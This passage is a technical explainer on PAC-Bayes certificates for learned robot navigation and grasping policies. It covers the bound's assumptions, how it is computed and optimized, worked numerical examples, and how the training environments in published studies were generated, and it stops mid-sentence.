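# PAC-Bayes certificates for learned robot control and navigation policies

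## What does a PAC-Bayes certificate for a robot policy promise?

A PAC-Bayes certificate is an upper bound on the average loss, often the failure rate, of a learned robot policy in new environments from the same source as its training environments. Researchers compute the bound from the policy's results in a finite number of training environments, and they choose in advance what chance of the bound being wrong they will tolerate. The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, which relates a program's performance on examples to its performance on new cases. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. "Bayes" refers to a probability distribution over candidate policies, which the designer fixes before looking at the data.

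*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) introduces the problem with a drone that has flown successfully through a thousand obstacle courses. Counting its crashes on those courses is not enough to determine how likely it is to fail on a new one, because the designer used the same courses to pick the policy.

This difficulty arises throughout machine learning, and the formulas for it in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2021) also apply to robots. Suppose a designer fixes one policy and then tests it on 1,000 randomly drawn courses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the policy's true failure rate exceeds its observed rate by more than about 4.8 percentage points. If the designer instead tests 50 policies on the same courses and keeps the one with the fewest crashes,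 that policy is more likely than the others to have had a lucky draw. To cover all 50 at once with the same confidence, the margin has to rise to about 6.5 points. The margin grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so this argument gives no bound for a neural network whose weights can take infinitely many values. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with the distance between the designer's weighting of the policies before seeing the courses and the weighting afterwards.

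### Environments, policies and distributions over policies

In this literature, an environment is everything outside the robot that affects one trial, such as an obstacle field, a gust of wind or an object on a table, including random starting conditions. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns current and sometimes past sensor readings into actions. A rollout is one run of a policy in one environment up to a fixed time limit. Each rollout receives a cost between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the failure rate. If the cost can also take values in between, a bound of 0.12 on the average cost does not mean that at most 12 percent of trials fail.

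The simplest example in the study by Majumdar and his co-authors is a simulated ground vehicle. It moves at a constant 2.5 metres per second through a walled area 10 metres square with 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures distances along 20 rays ahead of the vehicle, up to 5 metres. The policy steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so the vehicle turns away more strongly from near obstacles than from far ones. The 50 candidate policies differ only in their weights. Each rollout lasts five seconds (100 steps of 0.05 seconds), and the loss is 1 if the vehicle hits something and 0 otherwise.

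The training courses must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and drawing one does not affect the next. The vehicle example meets this requirement because a program picks the number, positions and radii of the cylinders afresh for each course.

The bound also uses two probability distributions over policies, a prior and a posterior. The designer fixes the prior without using the environments used to compute the bound. In the vehicle example, the prior gives each of the 50 policies the same weight. After seeing the results, the designer chooses a posterior, which would normally put more weight on policies that did well. Despite its name, the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule, and the bound holds for any choice of posterior. The robot then draws a policy at random according to the posterior's weights.

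The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite set of policies it is the sum, over all of them, of the posterior weight times the logarithm of the ratio of posterior weight to prior weight:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / P₀(i) )

The divergence is zero when the posterior equals the prior. If the posterior spreads its weight evenly over 10 of the 50 policies, the divergence is log 5, about 1.6. If it puts all its weight on one policy, the divergence is log 50, about 3.9. If it gives any weight to a policy that had zero probability under the prior, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. All else equal, the further a designer lets the data move the posterior from the prior, the larger the divergence and the weaker the guarantee.

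The training cost is the average cost over the training environments and over policies drawn from the posterior. Anyone with the training data can compute it. The true expected cost is the same average taken over the whole distribution of environments. It is unknown, and the certificate bounds it.

### The reduction to supervised learning

PAC-Bayes theory was developed mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to label inputs, for example by marking an e-mail as spam. A robot, by contrast, acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it senses next. Majumdar and colleagues apply the theory to robots by treating an entire rollout as a single prediction.

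| Supervised learning | Policy learning | Ground-vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Environment | One course of cylinders |
| Predictor, from input to label | Rollout function, from environment to trajectory | Simulation of the vehicle under one policy |
| Loss | Cost | 1 for a collision within five seconds, otherwise 0 |

The trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces in a given environment, takes the place of the label in supervised learning. The cost function scores whatever trajectory results, so no correct trajectory is needed for comparison. With this correspondence, the supervised-learning theorem applies to robots with only the names changed, and no new proof is needed. Other bounds from learning theory can be carried over in the same way, and the authors mention those based on algorithmic stability and on sample compression.

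A whole course therefore counts as one data point. Successive measurements along a robot's path depend on one another, so a standard PAC-Bayes bound does not apply directly to a dataset made of them, as Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*. Under the reduction, dependence between steps within a rollout does not invalidate the bound, but a vehicle that takes 100 steps in each of 1,000 courses supplies only 1,000 data points.

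### What the bound assumes

The central assumption is that a single distribution, which can be unknown, generates the environments, and that the training set consists of i.i.d. draws from it. This is easy to accept for courses produced by a random generator, but open to doubt for objects from a catalogue or rooms in real buildings. The prior must also be independent of the training draws, but it need not be accurate, because a poor prior loosens the bound without invalidating it.

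Costs must also lie in a bounded range. A collision indicator does, but costs such as energy use or tracking error have no natural upper limit. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) argues against capping them because the worst controller in the set would then determine the bound.

Finally, the designer must be able to compute the cost of any candidate policy in every training environment. The designer can do this in a simulator, or on the robot itself if failures are harmless, as when a gripper drops an object. Testing on the robot removes the need for a model of it. The bound still applies if the robot's motors or sensors behave randomly, provided that the designer can sample the disturbances and that they are independent of the choice of policy.

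PAC-Bayes control places few restrictions on the robot or its surroundings. The dynamics may be nonlinear, or may switch abruptly, as when a foot strikes the ground. The robot needs no map of the new environment. The sensor may be a camera that no one can describe in equations, as long as someone can simulate or run it. The designer also does not have to specify the distribution of environments, which is the method's clearest difference from older ones. Robust control, which designs for the worst case within a stated range of uncertainty, requires an explicit description of that range. Majumdar and his co-authors consider such a description realistic for a robot's own dynamics but not for the geometry of the places it will visit. Other planners rely on an emergency manoeuvre, such as a stop or a circling flight path, always working, which can make the robot extremely cautious. Still others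 rely on wide gaps between obstacles, which real places rarely have. PAC-Bayes control uses a sample of environments instead of any such description, but its guarantee is weaker because it applies to average performance.

### Reading one certificate

With 1,000 training courses and a confidence parameter, delta, of 0.01, the bound on the ground vehicle's expected collision rate was 0.121. This means that, with probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the training courses, the learned policy distribution has an expected collision-free rate of at least 87.9 percent on new courses.

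"Collision-free" is defined by the cost function, which covers only the five seconds of the rollout, so a crash in the sixth second would not count. "New courses" means courses from the same generator, with the same range of cylinder numbers and sizes. "Policy distribution" refers to the posterior from which the robot draws its policy, and the figure averages over those draws. "Expected" means that 87.9 percent is a long-run average. Over 1,000 new courses, with a fresh policy draw for each, the expected number of collisions is at most 121, but the actual number may be higher or lower.

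The certified rate is a lower bound, so the policy may do better. Having the generator made it possible to check this by running the policy distribution in 100,000 further courses, where it collided in about 8.8 percent of cases. The actual success rate was therefore about 91.2 percent, some three points above the certified 87.9 percent. Without such a generator, the lower bound may be the only information available about the policy's success rate.

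The two percentages in the certificate concern different random events. The 99 percent refers to the random draw of the training set. If a hundred laboratories each drew their own 1,000 courses, trained by the same procedure and computed their own bound, they would get different posteriors and different bounds, and on average at most one of the hundred bounds would fall below the true expected cost. A laboratory cannot tell from its training data whether its bound has failed, and the certificate does not limit how far the true cost can exceed a failed bound.

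If the training set was not one of the rare misleading ones, the trained vehicle has at least an 87.9 percent chance of getting through a new course with a newly drawn policy. The certificate does not give 99 percent confidence that the vehicle will get through the next course.

### What lies outside the promise

The bound applies to an average over courses, so a vehicle can satisfy it and still fail every time on some of them. Suppose one course in ten contains a dead end that no policy in the posterior can escape. The vehicle could crash on every such course, and on hardly any of the others, and still satisfy a bound of 0.121. The certificate does not identify the hard courses, so someone who has to operate on them cannot tell from it that the risk is higher there.

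The certificate also does not guarantee safety at every moment of a run. Each rollout yields a single number at its end, so the bound does not show when a failure occurs or how close the robot came to one. Properties that must hold throughout a run need a separate argument. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025), for instance, combines a PAC-Bayes bound on cost with neural network architectures that ensure stability by construction.

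The bound also applies only to the average over policies, so a single policy drawn from the posterior can fail much more often. A posterior could put 90 percent of its weight on a policy that fails 5 percent of the time and 10 percent on one that fails 70 percent of the time. The average failure rate is 0.115, within the bound, yet an operator who draws one policy and installs it permanently has a one-in-ten chance of getting the bad one. Because failure rates cannot be negative, a bound of 0.121 does limit policies that fail more than half the time to about 24 percent of the posterior's weight, but it does not give a failure rate for the one policy on the robot. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes the same limitation for classifiers, since practical applications often need a single deterministic predictor. Disintegrated bounds, which *A General Framework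 for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) develops, hold with high probability for one predictor drawn from the posterior. Majumdar and colleagues did not use them and left deterministic policies to future work, although they observe that safety-critical uses may well require such policies.

The basic certificate also stops applying when the environments change. If the cylinders become thicker or the light fades, the new courses come from another distribution, so the 87.9 percent figure no longer applies. Extensions cover limited changes, but they give a weaker bound and require an extra assumption about the size of the change.

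### Where the approach came from

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and McAllester (1998) proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. Bayesian methods let a designer build in prior knowledge, but their guarantees depend on that knowledge being right. PAC guarantees don't depend on it, but the bounds tend to be loose. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) describes the aim as combining an informative prior with guarantees that hold for every i.i.d. setting, whether or not the prior fits it.

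Fard and Pineau (2010) took the first step towards control in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among states and the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For finite sets of states, they bounded the error in an estimate of how much reward a policy will collect. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid with puddles, using a prior from another map. When the two maps were similar, the PAC-Bayes method fell 0.12 short of the best achievable reward, compared with 0.21 for a method that ignored the prior. When the maps differed greatly, the PAC-Bayes method fell 0.22 short, compared with 1.16 for an ordinary Bayesian method that trusted the prior. Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012) extended the theory to continuous states in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement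 Learning*. Experiments remained scarce, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) still described PAC-Bayes analysis as mainly theoretical.

In that earlier work, an agent gathers data in a decision process in order to do well in that same process. Majumdar and Goldstein (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, asked instead how a policy would perform in an environment it had never entered. Their conference paper set out the reduction and tested it on obstacle avoidance in simulation. The 2020 manuscript with Farid and Sonar added robotic grasping, random dynamics, shifted distributions and flights with a real drone. It appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* as *PAC-Bayes control* (February 2021). According to Sun and colleagues, later studies of robot learning use the bound to certify a policy after training and as the objective to minimize during training.

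## How is the bound computed, and how is a policy trained to lower it?

The same formula can serve for both training and certification because the designer knows all four of its inputs: the training cost, the divergence of the posterior from the prior, the number N of training environments, and the confidence parameter delta.

### The theorem

Every cost lies between 0 and 1, so one can treat the training cost and the true expected cost like the probabilities of heads for two biased coins. The KL divergence between two such coins, written in lower case to distinguish it from the divergence between distributions over policies, is

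kl(p‖q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with natural logarithms. It grows faster near the ends of the scale: kl(0‖0.05) is about 0.051, while kl(0.50‖0.55) is only about 0.005. A training cost near zero therefore limits the true cost more tightly than a training cost near one half.

Let C_S(P) be the training cost of a posterior P and C_D(P) its true expected cost. For at least eight i.i.d. environments, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of those environments,

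kl( C_S(P) ‖ C_D(P) ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N / delta) ] / N

for every posterior P at once. This version comes from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, who first circulated the note in 2004. The words "for every posterior at once" matter most for training. They allow the designer to search through all possible posteriors, using the same environments throughout, and to keep the one with the lowest bound.

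The right-hand side is the allowed gap between training cost and true cost. The first term in the numerator is the divergence from the prior. The logarithm is the sum of log(1/delta), which depends on the chosen confidence level, and log(2√N), which comes from the proof. For delta = 0.01 and N = 1,000, these are about 4.6 and 4.1. The log(2√N) term grows slowly, from 3.0 at N = 100 to 5.3 at N = 10,000, so dividing by N more than offsets this growth.

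Maurer's proof begins with one policy fixed in advance. Let c be its true expected cost and ĉ its average cost over the N environments. Over draws of the training set, exp(N · kl(ĉ‖c)) averages at most 2√N for any value of c. This step needs the i.i.d. assumption. The same bound holds if the policy is drawn from the prior P₀, provided that the prior does not depend on the environments. Switching from the prior to the posterior P can increase the average, but subtracting KL(P‖P₀) in the exponent offsets the increase. Hence exp(N · kl(C_S‖C_D) − KL(P‖P₀)) also averages at most 2√N, even if the designer picks P after seeing the results. By Markov's inequality, this non-negative quantity exceeds 2√N/delta with probability at most delta. Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the theorem.

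Earlier versions had log(2N) in place of log(2√N) and divided by N − 1. With 10,000 samples, Maurer's change lets the same numerical bound hold with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. He also showed that for costs of 0 and 1 the average in the first step is at least √N, so removing the log(2√N) term would take a different kind of proof. Other bounds shrink or remove this term but multiply the divergence by a constant greater than one, which makes them looser overall when the divergence is large, as it usually is in machine learning.

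### Solving for the true cost

The theorem bounds the KL divergence between the training cost C_S and the true cost, but the designer needs an upper bound on the true cost itself. The tightest one the theorem gives is the KL inverse, the largest q for which kl(C_S‖q) does not exceed the theorem's right-hand side. The KL inverse has no simple formula, so Majumdar and colleagues compute it by convex optimization. They do this because the Newton-type methods in earlier work are not guaranteed to find the right solution. Bisection also works, since kl(p‖q) increases as q rises above p.

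For training, an explicit formula is more convenient. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p‖q) is at least 2(q − p)². Putting this into the theorem and taking the square root gives

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √R, where R = [ KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N / delta) ] / (2N)

The term √R acts as a regularizer, a penalty that discourages a policy from fitting its training environments too closely. The resulting bound is never tighter than the KL inverse, because Pinsker's inequality replaces kl with a smaller quantity. The gap between the two bounds is largest when costs are low, as they are for a good policy.

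*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) introduced a form that does better at low costs. It starts from a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, in which kl(p‖q) is at least (q − p)²/(2q) when q is larger than p. The unknown q now appears on both sides, but the result is a quadratic inequality in √q, and solving it gives

C_D(P) ≤ ( √(C_S(P) + R) + √R )²

Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, brought this quadratic form to robot policies and proved that it is tighter than the square-root form exactly when its own value is below 1/4. If the value is at most 1/4, then √(C_S + R) + √R is at most 1/2. Multiplying both sides by 2√R and adding C_S turns the left side into the quadratic bound and the right side into C_S + √R. Each step is reversible, so the converse also holds. Their training procedure uses the square-root form while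 the quadratic bound is above 1/4 and the quadratic form once that bound is below 1/4.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer gives 50 policies equal prior weight, tests them all on 1,000 courses, and puts all the posterior weight on one that collides on 8 percent of the courses. The divergence is log 50, or 3.91. With delta = 0.01, the logarithmic term is log(6,325), or 8.75. These add up to a numerator of 12.66. Dividing by 1,000 gives an allowed distance of 0.01266, and R is half of that, 0.00633.

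| Form of the bound | Calculation | Certified cost |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.08 + √0.00633 | 0.160 |
| Quadratic | (√0.08633 + √0.00633)² | 0.139 |
| KL inverse | largest q with kl(0.08‖q) ≤ 0.01266 | 0.130 |

All three figures use the same data and assumptions. A designer who used only the square-root form would report a collision-rate bound three percentage points higher than necessary.

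Raising the confidence level loosens the bound less by comparison. Reducing delta from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the numerator and raises the KL inverse to only about 0.140.

Spreading the weight over several policies can give a better certificate than putting it all on the best one, because it lowers the divergence. With equal weight on ten policies, the divergence falls to 1.61. If those ten collide on 8.5 percent of courses on average, the KL inverse is about 0.131, almost the same as for the best policy alone. If their average were 8.3 percent, the mixture would have the better certificate.

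For a choice of one policy out of 50, PAC-Bayes does not give the lowest bound either. Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 6.5 points to cover all 50 candidates, gives 0.145, while the square-root PAC-Bayes bound is 0.160. The extra 1.5 points come from the term log(2√N), which is needed for the guarantee to hold for every possible posterior. The larger margin is worth accepting when the posterior stays spread out or when there are infinitely many policies to choose from.

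### Training over a finite set of policies

With a finite set of policies, the designer runs every policy in every training environment and records each policy's average cost. The training cost of a posterior is the weighted average of these costs, which is linear in the weights. Minimizing it alone would put all the weight on the policy with the lowest average cost. The square-root bound adds the penalty to the training cost, and the square root makes the bound hard to minimize with standard solvers.

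Majumdar and colleagues deal with the square root by introducing a single number, lambda, for the margin between the training cost and the bound. Once lambda has a fixed value, the penalty becomes a limit on the divergence:

KL(P‖P₀) ≤ 2N · lambda² − log(2√N / delta)

The designer then finds the weights with the lowest training cost within that limit. This is a relative entropy program, a convex problem with a linear objective and constraints on KL divergences. Any local optimum of a convex problem is also a global optimum, so a solver can find the best answer to any desired precision. The designer solves this program for many values of lambda and keeps the lowest bound.

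In the example with 1,000 courses, no posterior satisfies the limit if lambda is below 0.066. The limit on the divergence is about 1.05 at a lambda of 0.070, 2.50 at 0.075, and 4.05 at 0.080. The divergence from a uniform prior over 50 policies cannot exceed 3.91, so raising lambda above 0.080 allows no additional posteriors. Searching between 0.066 and 0.080 therefore covers every trade-off between trusting the prior and trusting the data.

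The quadratic form requires a search over two numbers, a margin and the training cost. Veer and Majumdar showed how to confine both to short intervals. Their program steps through possible training costs and finds the best margin for each by bisection. The optimization takes about a second on a desktop computer. Nearly all the time goes into the rollouts, which took about 520 minutes for a simulated four-legged robot with 50 policies and 4,000 terrains.

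### Training a neural network

A network's weights can take infinitely many values, so no table of average costs is possible. Majumdar and colleagues use normal (Gaussian) distributions instead. The posterior gives each weight its own mean and variance, and so does the prior. The divergence then has an exact formula, a sum with one term for each weight:

½ · [ s/s₀ + (m − m₀)²/s₀ − 1 + log(s₀/s) ]

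Here m and s are the posterior mean and variance of the weight, and m₀ and s₀ are those of the prior. If the prior variance is 0.01, moving the posterior mean 0.1 away from the prior mean adds 0.5 to the divergence, and moving it 0.3 away adds 4.5. Making the posterior standard deviation half that of the prior adds about 0.32.

Training follows the gradient of the square-root bound, the direction in which a small change of the means and variances raises it fastest, and moves the opposite way. Each step has the same structure:

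1. The program draws one random number from a standard normal distribution for each weight, multiplies it by that weight's standard deviation and adds the mean. This gives one concrete policy.
2. It runs the policy in the training environments, computes the average cost and adds the penalty √R.
3. It works out how the result would change with each mean and each variance, and adjusts them slightly to lower it. It adjusts the logarithm of the variance, so that the variance itself can never become negative.

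A fresh random draw at each step makes the average cost a noisy but unbiased estimate of the training cost. However, a collision indicator has zero gradient almost everywhere, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change whether the robot crashes. The designer therefore trains on a smooth surrogate cost. For the ground vehicle, the surrogate was the negative of the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The certificate is still computed with the original cost, so it remains valid even if a poor surrogate leads to a poor policy.

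After training, one obstacle remains. The training cost is an average over all policies in the posterior, and with a continuous posterior nobody can compute that average exactly. The designer draws a large number M of policies, runs each in every training environment, and averages. The sample might be a lucky one, so the estimate needs a correction of its own:

corrected training cost = largest q with kl(estimate‖q) ≤ log(2 / delta′) / M

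This correction fails with probability at most delta′. The designer then uses the corrected training cost in the KL inverse instead of the exact one. The two failure probabilities add up, so the final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − delta − delta′.

With 30,000 policy draws and delta′ = 0.001, an estimate of 0.080 becomes about 0.086. With 1,000 draws it would become about 0.118, an increase larger than the difference between the square-root form and the KL inverse in the worked example. More draws require no new environments, but they do take computing time, since running 30,000 policies in 100 environments requires three million rollouts.

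### Why the prior matters so much

In a large network, changes to the distribution of each weight add up to a large divergence. Halving the standard deviation of 10,000 weights adds about 3,200 to the divergence, without any change in their means. With 1,000 training environments, the certified cost would then exceed 0.95 even if the robot never failed in training. Useful certificates for networks therefore depend on a prior that is already good, so that the posterior can stay close to it.

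The clearest measurements of this effect come from image classification. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) compared several objectives for training networks to recognize handwritten digits. They tested each with a prior centred on random weights and with one centred on weights learned from half of the training images. For the learned prior, they computed the certificate only on the remaining half, which keeps the prior independent of the data in the bound.

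| Convolutional network for digits | Certified error, random prior | Test error, random prior | Certified error, learned prior | Test error, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the quadratic form | 21.7% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Trained on the square-root form | 22.8% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Trained with a reduced divergence penalty | 36.5% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

Learning the prior cut the certified error by a factor of about 14 for the quadratic form, while switching between the quadratic and square-root forms changed it by about one percentage point or less. With the random prior, reducing the penalty gave a network with few test errors but a much worse certificate. A network with a lower certified error is therefore not necessarily better, because the certificate also depends on how far training moved the weights.

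Robot designers learn their priors from demonstrations or by evolution strategies, a form of trial and error. Veer and Majumdar add a step that keeps the divergence small. They draw 50 policies from a learned Gaussian prior, give each the same weight in a new prior, and optimize the posterior over those 50 alone. The divergence then cannot exceed log 50, however large the network is, but the posterior can only mix the 50 sampled policies.

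Designers who try several priors on the same environments and publish the best certificate need another correction. The theorem covers every posterior for a single prior, so retraining with different step sizes needs no correction beyond the one for sampling policies. Each additional prior requires a separate application of the theorem, and covering k priors with the same total failure probability adds log k to the numerator. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculated that even 42 million combinations of settings would barely affect their figures, because they computed the bound on 30,000 images. The correction matters more in robot studies, which have fewer environments. In the worked example, choosing among 100 priors would raise the certified cost from 0.130 to about 0.140.

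### Other objectives built on the same idea

*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* replaces the search over Gaussians with a direct formula. Its bound applies to one controller drawn from the posterior. For costs between 0 and 1 it is

true cost ≤ training cost + [ log(posterior density / prior density) + log(1/delta) ] / lambda + lambda / (8N)

where lambda is a positive number fixed in advance and the densities are those of the drawn controller. The posterior that minimizes this bound on average is a Gibbs distribution, which multiplies the prior density of each controller by exp(−lambda × training cost) and rescales the result. It is easy to write down and hard to sample from, so Boroujeni and her co-authors use approximate sampling methods. The delta in this bound covers the draw of the controller as well as the draw of the data.

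*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the dependence between successive steps, which the rollout-level reduction avoids. Its bound includes the mixing time, roughly the number of steps a process takes before its state barely depends on where it started, and its algorithm minimizes the bound while the robot explores. *PAC-DP* (2026) adds a divergence penalty to the training of diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. These policies succeeded more often than ordinary diffusion policies in standard manipulation tasks and on a real arm, especially when there were few demonstrations. But the bound limits the error in removing noise, and an operator cannot get a failure rate from it because small errors in imitation can still make a robot drop an object.

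### The ground-vehicle results

Majumdar and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on the ground vehicle, which measures depth along 20 rays spread up to 60 degrees to either side. The policy multiplies the inverse of each measured distance by that ray's steering gain, and the sum of these products sets the difference in speed between the left and right wheels. The policy has no memory of earlier measurements.

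In the finite set, the gain changes linearly with the angle of the ray, and the rays on the left mirror those on the right. The line is set by the gain straight ahead and the angle at which the gain reaches zero. Ten values for the gain and five for the angle give 50 policies. Each rollout took about 0.01 seconds to simulate, so running 50 policies on 1,000 courses took about eight minutes on a single processor. The researchers tried 100 values of lambda and computed the final bounds with the KL inverse at delta = 0.01. They then estimated the true cost from 100,000 new courses.

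| Training courses | Certified collision rate | Estimated true rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

Increasing the number of courses from 100 to 10,000 cut the difference from 9.1 points to 1.3, but the true collision rate stayed between 8.3 and 8.8 percent and was slightly higher with 1,000 courses than with 100. With so few policies to choose from, 100 courses were enough to find good ones, and the other 9,900 mainly tightened the bound on their collision rate.

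Even with zero divergence, the KL inverse gives the 100-course bound of 0.178 only if the training cost is about 0.049 or less. The learned policies therefore collided on at most about 5 percent of their training courses, compared with 8.7 percent of new ones. The training result alone would have underestimated the collision rate by nearly half, whereas the certificate's bound was above it.

For the continuous version, the researchers dropped the straight-line rule and kept only the requirement that the left and right gains mirror each other, which left ten numbers to learn. The prior was a Gaussian with variance 0.01 around one of the straight-line policies. Training used 100 courses. Delta was 0.009 for the theorem and delta′ was 0.001 for the 30,000 sampled policies, so the overall confidence was again 99 percent.

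The certified collision rate was 0.224, and the estimated true rate was about 0.075. Most of this gap comes from the small number of courses. Even if a distribution of policies had a training cost of 0.075 and had not moved from the prior, the KL inverse with 100 courses would be about 0.220. The vehicle drove better than any of the mixtures of 50 policies, but its certificate was worse than the 0.178 for the finite set with the same number of courses, because the policies in that set had collided so rarely in training.

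### How many environments a low failure rate requires

The smallest bound that the theorem can give follows from setting the training cost and the divergence to zero. The robot has then never failed in training, and the designer has learned nothing that moved the posterior from the prior. Since kl(0‖q) equals −log(1 − q), the KL inverse becomes

q = 1 − exp( −log(2√N / delta) / N )

which is close to log(2√N / delta) / N when N is large. For delta = 0.01, the floor is as follows.

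| Training environments | Lowest possible certified failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.87% |
| 10,000 | 0.099% |
| 100,000 | 0.011% |

Certifying a failure rate of 0.1 percent takes about 9,900 environments with no failures. The quadratic form of the bound would need about 20,500 environments to certify the same rate, and the square-root form about 6.6 million.

A designer would need nearly half of the 9,900 environments even without PAC-Bayes. By the exact calculation for independent trials, a designer who tests one policy, fixed beforehand, and sees no failures needs 4,603 environments to show with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent. The term log(2√N) in the PAC-Bayes bound accounts for the rest. Learning raises the requirement further, to about 14,000 environments if the designer picks one policy out of 50, and to about 111,000 if the divergence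 is 100, which is small for a neural network. Both figures also assume no failures.

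## Where do the training environments come from, and are they independent samples?

A PAC-Bayes certificate applies to the distribution that produced the training environments, so its usefulness to an operator depends on how the researchers obtained them. In the main robot studies, computer programs generated the environments. Some programs draw every varying feature from a range of numbers, while others pick objects from a finite collection of 3D models. All training rollouts ran in one physics simulator, PyBullet. Each bound therefore covers simulated trials, and extending it to a physical robot requires a further assumption about the simulator's accuracy.

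### How each study generates its environments

Majumdar and colleagues wrote three generators. The first makes the cylinder courses for the ground vehicle, which always starts from the same point and faces the same way. The second simulates similar courses in a netted area, 7 metres by 18, for the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone with wings and four rotors. The third, for grasping, uses 2,000 objects that the researchers picked at random from ShapeNet, a collection of more than 50,000 3D models. It scales each object to fit a size limit, gives it a random mass and inertia, and drops it onto a table. It limits the tilt in one direction so that objects land upright. The certificate therefore gives little assurance about grasping a bottle that is lying on its side.

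Veer and Majumdar simulated a drone in a tunnel full of cylinders at random angles, and a four-legged robot on terrain with random slopes. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) started from human demonstrations and trained policies for grasping mugs, pushing boxes and crossing a furnished home.

| Task | What varies | What stays fixed | N | Population the certificate covers |
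|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle among cylinders | Number (20 to 40), positions and radii (5 to 20 cm) of cylinders | Walls, starting point, speed | 100 to 10,000 | Courses from this program |
| Swing drone among cylinders | Layout of the cylinders | Flight area, speed, height | 1,000 | Simulated layouts in this area |
| Drone in a tunnel | Positions, radii (5 to 30 cm) and angles of cylinders | The tunnel | 1,000 to 4,000 | Tunnels from this program |
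| Four-legged robot on slopes | Slope angles (0 to 35 degrees) | Distance to the finish line (6 m) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Terrains with slopes in this range |
| Grasping varied objects | Object, mass (50 to 150 g), inertia, drop orientation | The ShapeNet collection, size limit | 2,000 | Resized ShapeNet objects, mostly upright |
| Grasping mugs | Size, mass (100 to 500 g), position, rotation | Base shapes, friction | 500 | Resized copies of the training set's base mugs |
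| Pushing boxes | Three side lengths, mass (100 to 200 g), position, rotation | Friction, target region | 500 to 2,000 | Boxes within these ranges |
| Crossing a home | Choice and placement of one table and one chair | The home, starting point, target | 500 and 1,000 | This home, with furniture from the same lists |

N does not include the environments used to build the prior. Veer and Majumdar trained their priors on 480 separate tunnels for the drone and 10 separate terrains for the four-legged robot. Ren and colleagues collected demonstrations in 60 mug environments, 150 box environments and 100 furniture layouts. The environments used for the prior may come from a different distribution than the N training environments, because the prior does not have to be accurate.

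The slopes and boxes, like the cylinder courses, are i.i.d. by construction. Features held fixed across environments still limit the population. For instance, every mug and box has the same friction coefficient, so neither certificate covers unusually slippery ones.

The 2,000 ShapeNet objects are all different and come from a finite list, so they are not quite independent draws. This is harmless here because the list is 25 times longer than the sample, and avoiding repeats tends to make an average more accurate. But these objects represent only ShapeNet, which is not a random sample of the world's objects, so the certificate cannot account for any difference between ShapeNet's objects and those in people's kitchens.

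### Are 500 resized mugs 500 independent samples?

Ren and colleagues gathered 50 mug models of diverse shapes from ShapeNet and split them into three sets, for demonstrations, PAC-Bayes training and testing. A program then resized each model at random to make many mugs, with diameters from 8.5 to 13 centimetres. Each of the 500 training environments contains a different resized mug in a different position. They do not report how many of the 50 models went into each set. If the split was equal, the training set had about 17 models, and each model supplied about 29 of the 500 mugs.

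Whether the 500 mugs are independent samples depends on which population they are meant to represent. Suppose the program picks one of the 17 base mugs at random for each environment, resizes it, and chooses a mass and position. With the 17 shapes fixed in advance, the draws are independent and the theorem applies. The certificate then covers new resized copies of these 17 mugs.

The 500 mugs are not independent samples of mugs in general. If one copy of a base mug is hard to grasp because of its rim shape, the other 28 copies probably are too.

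Suppose that one mug in ten has a shape the policies can never grasp. A random set of 17 base mugs has about a one in six chance (0.9 to the power 17) of containing no such shape. The 500 resized copies would then contain none either, and the computed bound could be 7 percent, as it was in this study, although the policies would fail on at least 10 percent of all mugs. With 500 independently drawn mugs, the chance of drawing no such mug would be practically zero. The confidence parameter of 0.01 does not cover this failure because it applies to the draw of resized copies, not to the choice of base mugs.

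Survey statisticians describe this loss of information by an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For groups of equal size it is

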